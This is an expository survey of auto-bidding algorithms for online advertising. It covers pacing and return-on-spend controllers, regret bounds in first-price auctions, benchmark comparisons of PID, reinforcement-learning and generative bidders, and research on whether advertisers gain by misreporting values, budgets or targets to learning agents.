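*Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang, 2022) adapted the method to a value maximiser with a return-on-spend constraint in truthful auctions. The agent bids w·(1 + 1/λ), where w = T·v is the amount the target rate allows for an item and λ is the target's shadow price in these units. After each win, it multiplies λ by e^(−α·g), where α is the step size and g is w minus the payment.

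With a $6 target and λ at 1, the agent bids $12 for a conversion. If it wins and pays $2, it is $4 under the target, and with a step size of 0.05 its next bid rises to $13.33. If it then pays $13 for a second conversion, it is $3 over the target across the two, and its bid falls to $11.16.

The exponential makes the penalty grow fast. Feng and colleagues scale values and payments to lie between 0 and 1 and set the step at 1/√N. Once the accumulated overshoot passes √N·log N, λ exceeds N. From then on, no single win can add more than 1/N to the overshoot, so the remaining auctions together add at most about one unit. This gives regret of order √N and a total overshoot of at most 2√N·log N. They also tried a squared penalty but found it too weak to give a good guarantee.

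The permitted overshoot is 2.8% of the auctions' maximum possible total value for a million auctions and 18% for 10,000, so the guarantee again protects large campaigns much better than small ones.

An agent can also obey the target strictly by first bidding exactly w, which can only build up room, and switching to the learning rule once the room covers the worst possible overshoot. Regret then rises to order √N·log N, provided the market offers enough bargains to build that room. The researchers say this opening phase may be longer than necessary. They suggest pausing to rebuild room only when the agent is about to break its target, but have not proved that this works as well.

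An agent that has a budget as well as a target must also learn the budget's shadow price, and both prices enter one bid formula, as in the linear programme. This is awkward for a platform whose budget and target controllers are separate systems. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (2023) proves that the simpler method of running them in sequence, with one controller scaling the other's bid, can go badly wrong. For any tuning of such an agent, there is a market in which it either overshoots its target or loses value in proportion to the number of auctions. In one construction, the budget controller can't lower the bid fast enough, so the agent runs out of money after at most 36% of the auctions and gets no more than 60% of the achievable value. Running the two controllers separately and entering the lower of their two bids avoids the problem and does almost as well as the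 full formula.

### Why first-price auctions are harder to learn

In first-price auctions, the agent must learn how likely each possible bid is to win, and then decide how far below value to bid. Learning one number for each constraint isn't enough, because no single multiplier is right for every auction.

How quickly an auto-bidder learns depends on what the platform reveals about each auction. If the platform always reveals the highest rival bid, the agent can work out what any other bid would have earned. If it tells only losers, a winner knows that a higher bid would also have won, at a higher price, but can't work out the result of a lower bid. If bidders learn only whether they won, a loser can't tell how much more it should have bid.

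| What a first-price bidder learns | Order of regret | Over a million auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rival bid, every time | √N | 1,000 |
| Highest rival bid, after a loss | √N or N^(7/12) | 1,000 or 3,200 |
| Win or loss only | N^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The two rates in the middle row come from different models of a bidder with a budget. *Learning to Bid in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budgets* (2023) reaches √N by assuming that the bidder's values are independent of its rivals' bids. *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2022) has the worse rate, in a model that also discounts future gains. No algorithm can improve on the N^(2/3) in the last row, even for a bidder without a budget.

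An auto-bidder can also keep the single multiplier and accept a weaker benchmark. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) notes that many earlier papers do this, although a single multiplier isn't optimal. Gaitonde and colleagues defend it because an outside agent usually can't see the platform's click predictions, so it can only submit one number for the platform to multiply by its own estimate. Their version of dual gradient descent has regret of at most order N^(3/4) against the best fixed multiplier in a wide class of auctions, including first-price auctions. In simulations based on Bing data, with every agent learning at once, regret grew more slowly than N^(3/5).

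### What platforms run

Most production systems use a PID controller, a standard engineering method also used in thermostats and cruise control. It adjusts the bid according to the current error (the proportional term), the accumulated error (integral) and the change in the error (derivative). The error can be the gap between actual and planned spending, or between actual and target cost. Dual gradient descent is similar to a PID controller with only the integral term, because as long as c stays above zero, c equals the step size times total overspending so far.

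Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* that PID remains the core of auto-bidding systems at LinkedIn, Yahoo, Alibaba and elsewhere. Its weakness is that one fixed setting has to serve hundreds of thousands of different campaigns.

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed rule with one learned from experience. Every half hour or so, the software checks the campaign's state, such as the time and money left and how the cost so far compares with the target, and chooses how to change the multiplier. Its reward is the value won. Because random bids would put advertisers' money at risk, developers mostly train the software on logs of past bidding, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

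Generative bidders treat bidding as a prediction problem. A decision transformer, built like a language model, takes the sequence of past states, actions and results along with a desired final result, and predicts the next action. DiffBid, a diffusion model, generates a full course for the campaign that would reach the desired result, then works out which bids would produce that course. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) points out that these methods can't explore beyond the logs they learned from.

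### What the benchmarks found

Most public tests use data from Alibaba. The company ran a bidding competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and released *AuctionNet* (2024), a simulated ad market with 48 advertisers. The usual score is the number of conversions, with a penalty for exceeding the target CPA. An agent that wins 100 conversions at a CPA 20% above target scores 100/1.2², or about 69.

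Two recent papers evaluate bidders on AuctionNet's denser data. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* tests its own method, ADAPT, on the standard benchmark, which enters one advertiser at a time against fixed historical bids. In *PlatformBid*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have all 48 advertisers use the same method at once, with a price floor to stop them from bidding low together.

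| Bidder | Type | One at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Controller | – | 152 |
| USCB | Reinforcement learning | 157 | – |
| BCQ | Reinforcement learning | 321 | 170 |
| IQL | Reinforcement learning | 281 | 290 |
| DiffBid | Diffusion | 152 | – |
| Decision transformer | Generative | 329 | 288 |
| GAS | Transformer plus search | 359 | 314 |
| ADAPT | Transformer plus advertiser profiles | 367 | – |
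| BidFlow | Flow matching, related to diffusion | – | 348 |

The two columns come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but BCQ loses almost half its score when everyone uses it. Which method scores highest also depends on what the other advertisers use. When Yang and colleagues gave half the advertisers an ordinary decision transformer and used data with few conversions, their own BidFlow scored 36 and a modified decision transformer scored 44.

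In this table the simple controller comes last among the methods that ran at the same time. Pudovikov, Khirianova and colleagues (2025), in *Autobidding Arena*, found the opposite with data from the same competition. Well-tuned classical methods, including PID controllers and a bid proportional to predicted value, beat four reinforcement-learning bidders. The best of the four, CBRL, won 15,554 clicks at 0.42 each, and the worst, USCB, won 5,022 at 0.79. Three of the four exceeded the cap of 0.50 per click.

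Neither result settles the matter, because Pudovikov and colleagues tested weak learned bidders and *PlatformBid* tested a weak PID controller. Pudovikov and colleagues tuned the classical methods on one period and tested them on another, but ran the learned bidders with published or hand-picked settings. Their simulated market also caps the cost of a conversion at 0.05, a tenth of the cap for a click, although every conversion requires a click. The PID controller in *PlatformBid* adjusts bids using only the gap between actual and target CPA. It spent 54% of advertisers' budgets and still overshot the target by 39% on average. Pudovikov and colleagues' PID controller also tracks the budget, and applies its corrections to the formula from the linear programme.

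Both studies also simulate auctions of the second-price family, where, in theory, a single multiplier is nearly optimal and a complex bidder can improve results least. *BAT* includes logs from 10 million first-price auctions, but its baselines are controllers and other simple methods.

### Live tests

Experiments on real traffic show much smaller gains. At Pinterest, Zhou and colleagues kept the PID controller and used reinforcement learning only to adjust its settings once a day, choosing among nine combinations close to the existing ones. In a seven-day randomised test, the cost per click fell by a statistically significant 0.25%, while revenue stayed flat. If that drop applied to all of Pinterest's $4.2 billion in 2025 advertising revenue, it would save advertisers about $10 million a year. Over the next two months, clicks cost 0.7% to 1% less than in a small group of campaigns on the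 old settings, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

In the simulation, BidFlow beat the ordinary decision transformer by 21%. Yang and colleagues then tested it for 13 days on live-stream ads at Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform where several of them work. There it raised the company's measure of conversions by 0.68% over the heavily tuned version that Kuaishou already used. That tuning probably explains much of the difference between the two results, which is a reason to distrust large margins over untuned baselines in any of these papers.

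*PlatformBid* gives a bidding agent the explicit goal of raising the platform's revenue as well as the advertiser's conversions. Its table of live results therefore lists a 0.30% increase in advertiser spending as an improvement.

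## Does it pay to tell a learning agent one's true value?

In the models researchers have studied, an advertiser does best to report its true value to a learning agent in a first-price auction, but can often gain by misreporting it in a second-price auction. The reverse is true for advertisers who place their own bids.

Entering its true value may not be an advertiser's best choice, even though a no-regret agent does about as well as the best fixed bid in hindsight. The rivals' agents are learning too, and what they learn depends on the bids they face, and so on the value the advertiser gave its own agent.

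### A game between users

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, call the contest that results a meta-game. Each user knows its own value and reports a number, true or false, to its agent. The agents then play the same game against each other for many rounds, each maximising profit at the value it was given. Each user receives the long-run average result, calculated at its true value. If user i's true value is s_i, its payoff over N rounds is

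U_i = (1/N)·Σ u_i(s_i, a_t),

where a_t is the list of actions that all the agents took in round t. The reports don't appear in the formula, because they matter only through the actions. A meta-game is manipulation-free if no user can gain by misreporting while all the others are honest.

A companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), applies this to advertising. Two advertisers compete for the same kind of ad slot in every round, and their values never change. Their agents maximise profit, have no budget or target, and never bid above the value they were given.

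### Where no-regret agents end up

How much an advertiser gains from a report depends on the bids that the agents end up making. If every agent has no regret, the record of their joint bids approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no bidder could gain by always making one fixed bid while the others bid as before.

Many bidding patterns pass this test, including some that are very bad for the seller. Suppose two advertisers each value a slot at $1 in a first-price auction, and their agents always place the same bid, which is $0, $0.46, $0.64 or $0.73, each a quarter of the time. A coin toss breaks the tie, so each advertiser earns about 27 cents per auction. If one advertiser switched to a fixed bid of one cent while the other's bids stayed the same, it would win a quarter of the auctions and earn about 25 cents on average. A fixed bid of 47, 65 or 74 cents would earn about 26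 cents. Neither agent has any regret, yet the seller receives only 46 cents on average.

Common learning algorithms are mean-based, so they don't get stuck in this pattern. A mean-based algorithm almost never uses a bid that would have earned clearly less on average than another bid if used in every past auction. The best-known example is multiplicative weights, which gives every possible bid a weight, raises the weight after each auction according to what the bid would have earned, and draws the next bid at random in proportion to the weights.

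In the pattern above, a bid of one cent does at least as well as a bid of zero against everything the rival bids, and it earns 99 cents instead of 50 when the rival bids zero. A mean-based agent therefore stops bidding zero. Once both agents stop, the same argument rules out bids of 46 cents, then 64 cents. Kolumbus and Nisan prove more generally that if the joint record of two mean-based, no-regret agents converges, it contains no bid that another bid would match or beat against everything the rival still does.

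### Second-price auctions: the loser stops learning

Suppose two advertisers, one with a value of $1 and the other with a value of 50 cents, compete in repeated second-price auctions. Both report their true values to agents that bid using multiplicative weights. If the advertisers bid for themselves instead, each would bid its value, and the first would win every auction and pay 50 cents.

The agents start by bidding almost at random. Sometimes the 50-cent agent bids its full 50 cents and the $1 agent bids less, missing a profit it would have made by bidding 51 cents. These missed profits quickly shift the $1 agent's weight towards higher bids. Kolumbus and Nisan show that it bids 50 cents or less only a limited number of times, however long the auctions continue.

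After that, the 50-cent agent loses every auction whatever it bids, so all its possible bids earn zero and their relative weights stop changing. It keeps drawing bids from the whole range between zero and 50 cents, with somewhat more weight on the higher ones because they did better in the early rounds.

The winner pays the loser's bids. In simulations of 50,000 auctions, it paid 27 cents on average, slightly more than the 25 cents it would have paid if the loser's bids had been evenly spread. The theorem applies to multiplicative weights and guarantees only that the average price stays strictly below the loser's value. The average price was about 26 cents in simulations with two versions of follow the perturbed leader, another mean-based algorithm. It adds random noise to each bid's record and picks the bid with the best result.

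This is all consistent with the classical argument for bidding one's value, which is that no other bid ever does better. That is reason enough for someone who works it out in advance. But an agent that learns from results has to see other bids do worse to learn to bid its value, and a bidder that always loses never sees that.

The low price gives advertisers a reason to lie. Suppose an advertiser with a value of 40 cents faces one with a value of 50 cents. If the first advertiser tells its agent the truth, it always loses and earns nothing. If it says that a slot is worth $1, the agents behave as they did in the first example, so it wins every auction, pays 27 cents on average and makes an average profit of 13 cents.

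An even larger lie works better. The higher the reported value, the more of the agent's early bids are above 50 cents, and the fewer chances the rival's agent gets to learn that high bids are profitable. The price then falls towards 25 cents, half of what the rival reported. A very high report also makes it unprofitable for the rival to win the slots back. The rival would have to report even more, and would then pay about half of the first advertiser's report. If that report is well over $1, the rival would pay more than the 50 cents a slot is worth to it.

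In the equilibria that Kolumbus and Nisan find, one advertiser exaggerates its value as much as it can, and the other may report almost anything below a limit, so the slot can go permanently to the advertiser who values it less. The seller's revenue depends on the loser's arbitrary report, so Kolumbus and Nisan can't predict it. Their simulation of a generalised second-price auction with two ad positions shows the same pattern of bids.

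### First-price auctions: the loser keeps pushing

In a first-price auction, the winner's own bid sets the price, so its agent keeps trying lower bids. When it bids too low, the agent that had been losing wins a slot at a profit and learns to bid higher.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove this by looking at the lowest bid that each agent still uses. If the higher-value agent's lowest bid is below its rival's, that bid always loses, and the agent drops it because bidding the rival's value would earn something. If the rival's lowest bid is below the higher-value agent's, the rival drops it for the same reason, since bidding just under its own value would sometimes win at a profit. If the two lowest bids are equal, either agent gains by adding a cent to break the tie. The lowest bids can therefore only settle close to the rival's value, and the higher-value advertiser wins almost every time and pays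 about that amount.

To the users, this looks like a second-price auction, so none of them gains by lying about their value. The table shows the result for the 40-cent advertiser against an honest 50-cent rival.

| Auction between learning agents | Reports 40 cents | Reports $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Loses every time, earns 0 | Wins at about 27 cents, earns 13 cents |
| First-price | Loses every time, earns 0 | Wins at about 50 cents, loses 10 cents |

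The theorem requires the agents to be mean-based and their joint record of bids to settle. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that the theorem holds for multiplicative weights without the second condition, and in their single-slot simulations the bids did settle.

*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First-Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that convergence to a Nash equilibrium depends on how many mean-based bidders share the highest value. In a Nash equilibrium, no bidder could gain by changing its bid alone. With three or more such bidders, the bids converge. With two, the agents play an equilibrium in almost every round, but their bidding probabilities may never settle. With only one, the bids may never converge. This is the usual case in advertising, because two companies rarely value a click at exactly the same amount. However, the proof that bids may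 not converge uses follow the leader, an algorithm that always picks the bid with the best record so far and doesn't guarantee low regret, so it doesn't refute the conjecture about multiplicative weights.

The convergence condition is unnecessary if agents meet a stronger learning condition called no swap regret. An agent has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing one bid with another every time it used it, for example by bidding 31 cents whenever it bid 30. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, prove that with such agents the seller's average revenue ends up close to or above the second-highest value, even if the bids never settle. If agents can bid in k equal steps and the acceptable extra shortfall is ε, about k⁵/ε² auctions are enough, leaving out constants. For bids in one-cent steps up to a dollar and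 an extra shortfall of one cent, that is 100 trillion auctions. In their experiments the bids converged faster than this bound suggests.

### Two ad positions in a first-price auction

Telling a learning agent one's true value is no longer the best strategy in a first-price auction once there is a second ad position. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate a generalised first-price auction, which ranks ads by bid and charges each advertiser its own bid per click. Two advertisers both value a click at $1, and the top position gets twice as many clicks as the lower one.

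If both advertisers report their true values, their agents outbid each other in small steps until the price reaches 50 cents. An agent then earns 50 cents per click in the top position. It would earn the same total in the lower position, which gets half as many clicks but which an agent can get with a bid of zero. One agent drops its bid to zero, the other lowers its bid too, and they start outbidding each other again. The bids never settle, but their long-run distribution is stable enough for the researchers to fit a formula to it and calculate the outcome of each pair of reported values.

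| | First advertiser | Second advertiser | Seller's share of the total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a single auction | $0.50 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Learning agents, honest reports | $0.52 | $0.52 | 31% |
| Learning agents, strategic reports | $0.83 | $0.50 | 11% |

In the last row, the first advertiser reports the highest value it can and the second reports 54 cents. The second advertiser's agent therefore stops competing for the top position at 27 cents and mostly takes the lower position for free. The first advertiser gets the top position for an average of about 17 cents a click.

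The second advertiser would prefer the other role. But if both report very high values, their agents bid the price above what a click is worth and both lose money. This resembles the game of chicken. The advertiser that backs down ends up slightly worse off than if both had been honest, and the seller loses far more.

The formula fits the simulations closely, but Kolumbus and Nisan haven't proved that the agents must follow it. It is still fairly clear why honesty fails here. With one slot, a losing agent gets nothing, so it keeps competing almost up to its reported value. With two, it stops competing for the top slot at the price where the lower one becomes more profitable, and the user can change that price by reporting a different value.

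### The same incentive outside auctions

Learning agents create this incentive in other markets too. Kolumbus and Nisan show it in Cournot competition, where two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In their example, the price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. The average play of no-regret agents always approaches the game's only Nash equilibrium, so the effect of any report can be calculated exactly.

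| Costs reported to the agents | Output | Price | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 each | 2/3 | 1/36 each |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 (equilibrium) | 1/5 each | 3/5 | 1/50 each |

If the first firm understates its cost, its agent produces too much. That alone would reduce its profit, but the other firm's agent responds by producing less, which more than makes up for the loss. The firm gains because it can foresee this response, whereas its agent only reacts to what the other agent has done. Both firms have this incentive, but when both understate their costs, they earn 28% less than they would if both were honest, and their customers pay less.

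Misreporting doesn't always shift profits in this way. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, Kolumbus and Nisan find that each user can usually gain by lying if the other is honest. When both lie as well as they can, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

### The agent matters as much as the auction

The contrast between second-price and first-price auctions depends on how the agents bid. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, considers an agent that doesn't learn and simply bids the value it is given. The classical advice then holds, so an advertiser should report its true value in a second-price auction but not in a first-price auction, where doing so earns it nothing. If the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1, an advertiser with a value of 60 cents should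 report 30 cents in a first-price auction, which earns it 9 cents per auction on average.

Dube proves a general rule that the most a user can gain by lying is the difference between what it earns after an honest report and what it would earn from the best bid that any report could produce. The rule also covers limits placed on an agent. If the best bid is half the true value, but the agent never bids more than 40% of the value it is given, the user should inflate its report by 25% so that the agent can reach the best bid.

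Dube presents the findings of Kolumbus and Nisan as examples of this rule, but they are poor examples because the rule holds the rivals' bids fixed. When the 40-cent advertiser reports its true value in the second-price auction, its rival's agent settles on bids between 40 and 50 cents, so winning would always cost the advertiser more than a slot is worth to it. The advertiser gains from reporting $1 only because doing so changes how the rival's agent bids.

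### When second-price auctions work as intended

The second-price result depends on an agent that always loses and so never finds out what its bids are worth. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies a market where this doesn't happen. Every agent first bids at random for a period, and each bidder's value is redrawn every round. Mean-based agents then learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions with any number of bidders. In first-price auctions with two bidders and evenly distributed values, they learn to bid half their value, as classical theory predicts.

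Researchers disagree about which of the two changes matters more. Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the difference to the random phase. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, emphasise the changing values and argue that what matters most is whether the same bidder always wins. Either change gives the weaker bidder's agent some auctions that it can win at a profit by bidding up to its value.

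Random bidding is an expensive way to provide that experience. With two bidders, ten possible bids and evenly distributed values, Feng and colleagues' result guarantees truthful bidding 90% of the time only after at least 4.7 million random auctions. Their simulations converged much faster, but few advertisers would pay for even a short period in which the agent ignored what a click was worth.

In search advertising, however, values normally change, because the predictions and the competitors differ from one query to the next. An advertiser that loses most auctions will still win some, and its agent will learn from them. Kolumbus and Nisan accept that the seller should lose less with many advertisers than in their simulations, but they doubt that anyone can assume the losses are small. Their model fits best where a few advertisers compete for the same slot all day. Deng and colleagues give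 the example of large travel sites bidding on "hotel booking".

The speed of learning also matters. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that if the weaker bidder's agent learns much faster than the stronger one's, it comes to bid its true value in a second-price auction, because it settles on that bid while the stronger agent is still bidding low enough to be beaten. The theorem requires the ratio of the two learning rates to grow without limit as the number of auctions increases, so it doesn't cover a constant advantage, such as learning twice as fast. If the two agents learn at the same rate, the weaker one never becomes truthful, and this holds for nearly every truthful auction that doesn't use chance to choose the winner.

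Aggarwal and colleagues solve this by adding a little randomness to the auction. For instance, in a small share of auctions the seller could pick one bidder at random and offer it the slot at a random price, which it accepts if its bid is high enough. Bidding below value then misses some profitable offers, and bidding above value accepts some unprofitable ones, so even an agent that loses every ordinary auction can learn which bid is best. They prove that any truthful auction can be changed slightly in a similar way so that mean-based agents learn to bid the values they are given, however many bidders there are. The gain from lying to one's agent then shrinks towards zero. The advertiser that reported $1 when its value was 40 cents would win at about 50 cents and lose money.

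The seller loses revenue by doing this because a slot sometimes goes to the wrong bidder. If the seller must use one set of rules throughout, its loss compared with a second-price auction among truthful bidders grows like N^(3/4) over N auctions. If it uses the randomised auction only at the start and then switches to an ordinary second-price auction, the loss grows like √N. Over a million auctions, ignoring constants, switching reduces the loss from the revenue of about 32,000 auctions to that of about 1,000.

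### Agents that care less about payment

All these agents maximise profit, but most commercial ones are value maximisers. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds and agents in between. Each agent has a limit on spending relative to value and maximises value minus σ times payment, where σ is 1 for a profit maximiser and 0 for a value maximiser. The paper extends the earlier result to any mixture of these agents in repeated first-price auctions of a single slot. If the bids of mean-based agents settle down, the winning bid approaches the second-highest value, or the seller's minimum price if that is higher.

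The price in a first-price auction therefore doesn't depend on agents being sensitive to payment. This is reassuring about the price of a single slot sold repeatedly. But an advertiser that gives its agent a budget or an average-cost target can gain or lose from a false report in other ways, because the agent can offset an expensive slot with a cheap one.

The result also assumes mean-based learning. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that usually updates its value estimate only for the action it has just tried. Agents that use it have settled on low prices in some simulated first-price auctions.

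### Agents that can pay each other

Even in a first-price auction, honest reporting keeps prices up only if the agents cannot influence each other in other ways. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each user can program its agent to pay the others, depending on how everyone bids. The agents include these payments in their profit and learn as before.

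In a second-price auction, the advertiser with the highest value can have its agent pay each rival a tiny amount whenever the rival bids zero. Since the rivals would lose anyway, they learn to bid zero and collect the money. The advertiser also has its agent pay the others a huge penalty if the agent bids anything except the advertiser's true value. The agent quickly learns to avoid the penalty, so it rarely has to pay, and its bid stays high enough to deter the rivals. The advertiser wins every auction for almost nothing, and the seller's revenue falls to zero. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this is an approximate equilibrium with any number of bidders, meaning that no advertiser can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its payments.

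In a first-price auction, such payments have to be larger, because a rival that bids zero gives up a real chance of winning. With two bidders, the stronger one does best to pay its rival half of the rival's value whenever the rival bids zero. For advertisers with values of $1 and 50 cents, the formulas give these averages per auction.

| First-price auction | $1 advertiser earns | 50-cent advertiser earns | Seller receives |
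|---|---|---|---|
| No payments between agents | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Pays 25 cents for each zero bid | $0.56 | $0.25 | $0.10 |

The weaker advertiser now wins about 18% of the auctions, which wastes 9% of the total value, close to the maximum waste under this scheme for any pair of values. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, multiplicative-weights agents matched the predicted bids and winning rates. Kolumbus and colleagues also prove that with two bidders, every equilibrium of the game with payments leaves both advertisers better off and the seller worse off than if there were no payments. With more bidders, they show only that some bidder has an incentive to start paying.

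These results are theorems and simulations, and the paper gives no example of such payments in advertising. A company that sells ads would have no reason to build these payments into the bidding agent it supplies, and antitrust law restricts payments between competing companies. An outside bidding agent with access to money would be better placed to make the payments, and Kolumbus and colleagues point out that the rules for payments made by autonomous software are much less clear. In some blockchain markets, trading bots already pay to have their transactions processed first.

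## Does it pay to give the agent one's true budget and target?

Telling the agent the truth is not always best for the advertiser. Researchers have constructed markets in which an advertiser wins more by telling its agent a smaller budget or a lower target cost than its real one. Such markets exist for second-price auctions and, when agents bid optimally, for first-price auctions. The gain depends on how every rival's agent responds, so an advertiser would find it hard to know when a lie will work.

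The learning agents that Kolumbus and Nisan studied received a value for each slot. Commercial agents mostly receive a limit, such as a budget or target, and misstating it changes how the agent bids across many auctions.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, study a meta-game in which advertisers report budgets or targets to their agents. The agents bid against each other until they reach an auto-bidding equilibrium, where every agent stays within its reported limit and none can win more. Advertisers maximise value, but one that pays more than its true limit allows gets a payoff of minus infinity, so it never gains from a misreport that leads to overspending.

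An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible if no advertiser can ever gain by misreporting its budget or target. This definition is strict because the agents may reach any of several equilibria. As *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* points out, the worst outcome after an honest report must be at least as good as the best outcome after any lie.

### A smaller budget that wins more

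Two advertisers compete for four queries in second-price auctions. Advertiser 1 has a budget of $20 and advertiser 2 has $49. Neither has a target.

| Value of | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Advertiser 2 | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |

If both advertisers report their true budgets, bid multipliers of 0.7 for advertiser 1 and 0.91 for advertiser 2 form an equilibrium. Advertiser 1 wins queries 1 and 2 and pays 0.91 × $21 = $19.11. Advertiser 2 wins queries 3 and 4 and pays 0.7 × $50 = $35. Neither agent can afford another query, since query 3 would cost advertiser 1 a further $22.75 and query 2 would cost advertiser 2 a further $28.

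If advertiser 1 instead reports a budget of $10, its agent bids full value and advertiser 2's multiplier is 10/46, or about 0.22. Advertiser 1 wins queries 1, 2 and 3 and pays exactly $10. Advertiser 2 wins query 4 for $20 and has $29 left, so it cannot afford query 3, which would cost it $30. Halving its reported budget raises the value advertiser 1 wins from $42.10 to $72.10 and cuts its payment almost in half.

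The better allocation is also an equilibrium when advertiser 1 tells the truth. With multipliers of 1 and 20/46, it wins the same three queries for $20. Lying helps by ruling out the worse allocation. For advertiser 1 to win queries 1 and 2 with $10, advertiser 2's multiplier can be at most 10/21. For advertiser 1 to lose query 3 against that multiplier, its own must be below 0.4. Advertiser 2's agent could then buy queries 2, 3 and 4 for less than $36, so it would not buy only two of them.

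Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the allocation after the $10 report is the only possible one if no agent bids above value. This is a strong assumption for agents that maximise value within a budget, since they bid above value whenever their budget allows it. Without the assumption, multipliers of 0.54 and 1.12 are an equilibrium after either report, and in that equilibrium advertiser 1 wins only query 1. The false report can still help advertiser 1, but it no longer guarantees a better result.

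### Which auctions reward honesty

| Auction for each query | How agents bid | Honest reports always best? |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Uniform, which is optimal | No |
| Other truthful auctions that are symmetric and scale-invariant | Uniform, which is optimal | No |
| First-price | Optimal, with a separate bid for each query | No |
| First-price | Uniform, by rule | Yes |

A "no" means that an advertiser gains by lying in at least one market. An auction is symmetric if it treats all bidders alike, and scale-invariant if multiplying every bid by the same number leaves the winner unchanged. The result covers auctions that choose the winner partly by chance, as long as they always sell the slot. The proof shows that honesty could be safe in every market only if a bidder's chance of winning rose with the logarithm of the ratio between its bid and the other bid. That chance would be negative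 for a bid far enough below the other, so no auction of this kind makes honesty safe in every market.

Forcing agents to bid uniformly removes the gain from misreporting in the first-price auction, because each agent pays its own bids. Suppose two sets of multipliers each keep every agent within its limits, and each agent uses the higher of its two. Each agent then wins no more queries than it did in the set its multiplier came from, and pays the same price for each, so every agent is still within its limits. There is therefore one highest set of multipliers, and it is the only equilibrium. If advertiser 1 raises its reported budget, the old multipliers still satisfy every limit, so the new ones are at least as high. Prices rise or stay the same, the rivals win no more than before, and only advertiser 1 can gain.

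The four-query example shows the difference. In the table, we assume agents do not bid above value in the second-price auctions and advertisers can share a query when their bids tie.

| Advertiser 1 reports | Second-price, worst equilibrium | Second-price, best equilibrium | First-price, uniform bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (true) | $42.10 | $72.10 | $55.68 |
| $10 | $72.10 | $72.10 | $42.10 |

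However, the first-price auction also gives advertisers a reason to split their campaigns, because uniform bidding is not the best way to bid in it. In the earlier example, with ten conversions at each of $2, $4, $6, $8 and $14, a uniform first-price bidder with a $6 target gets 30 conversions. Suppose the advertiser can put the two cheapest groups into a campaign with a $4 target and the rest into one with an $8 target. If rivals' bids stay the same, it gets 40 conversions for $240, still an average of $6. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn about such splitting but leave it out of their model.

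How easily advertisers can split their campaigns may affect which auction a platform chooses. In November 2021, Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games to first-price, but kept second-price auctions for search and shopping. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, guess that Google treated them differently because search advertisers can divide the market by keyword and set a separate target for each part, while advertisers on content sites know too little about individual users to do the same.

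### Why a larger budget can win less

Alimohammadi and colleagues explain the problem using a market of very many queries, each too small to matter alone, sorted by the ratio of advertiser 1's value to advertiser 2's. If the agents use multipliers μ₁ and μ₂, advertiser 1 wins every query whose ratio is above r = μ₂/μ₁.

In a second-price auction, the rival's multiplier sets the price. Let W₂ be what advertiser 1's queries would be worth to advertiser 2, and W₁ what advertiser 2's queries would be worth to advertiser 1. If both agents spend their whole budgets, B₁ = μ₂·W₂ and B₂ = μ₁·W₁. Dividing one equation by the other gives

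B₁/B₂ = r·W₂/W₁.

If r rises, advertiser 1 wins fewer queries, so W₂ falls and W₁ rises, which lowers the right-hand side. But r also appears there directly, which raises it. When many queries have ratios close to r, the first effect is stronger, so a larger B₁ goes with a lower threshold and more queries for advertiser 1, and it is safe to report the true budget. When few queries have ratios close to r, hardly any change hands, so the second effect is stronger and a larger B₁ goes with a higher threshold and fewer queries.

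The same equation applies to first-price auctions when agents bid optimally, because an agent that wins by matching the highest rival bid pays the same price as in a second-price auction.

Honesty is therefore safest when the two advertisers' values are closely aligned. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, for two advertisers with budgets, honesty is safe if, with the queries sorted by increasing ratio, advertiser 2's value never falls from one query to the next and the ratio rises at a constant or slowing rate. Both advertisers then value the same queries most and compete hard for all of them.

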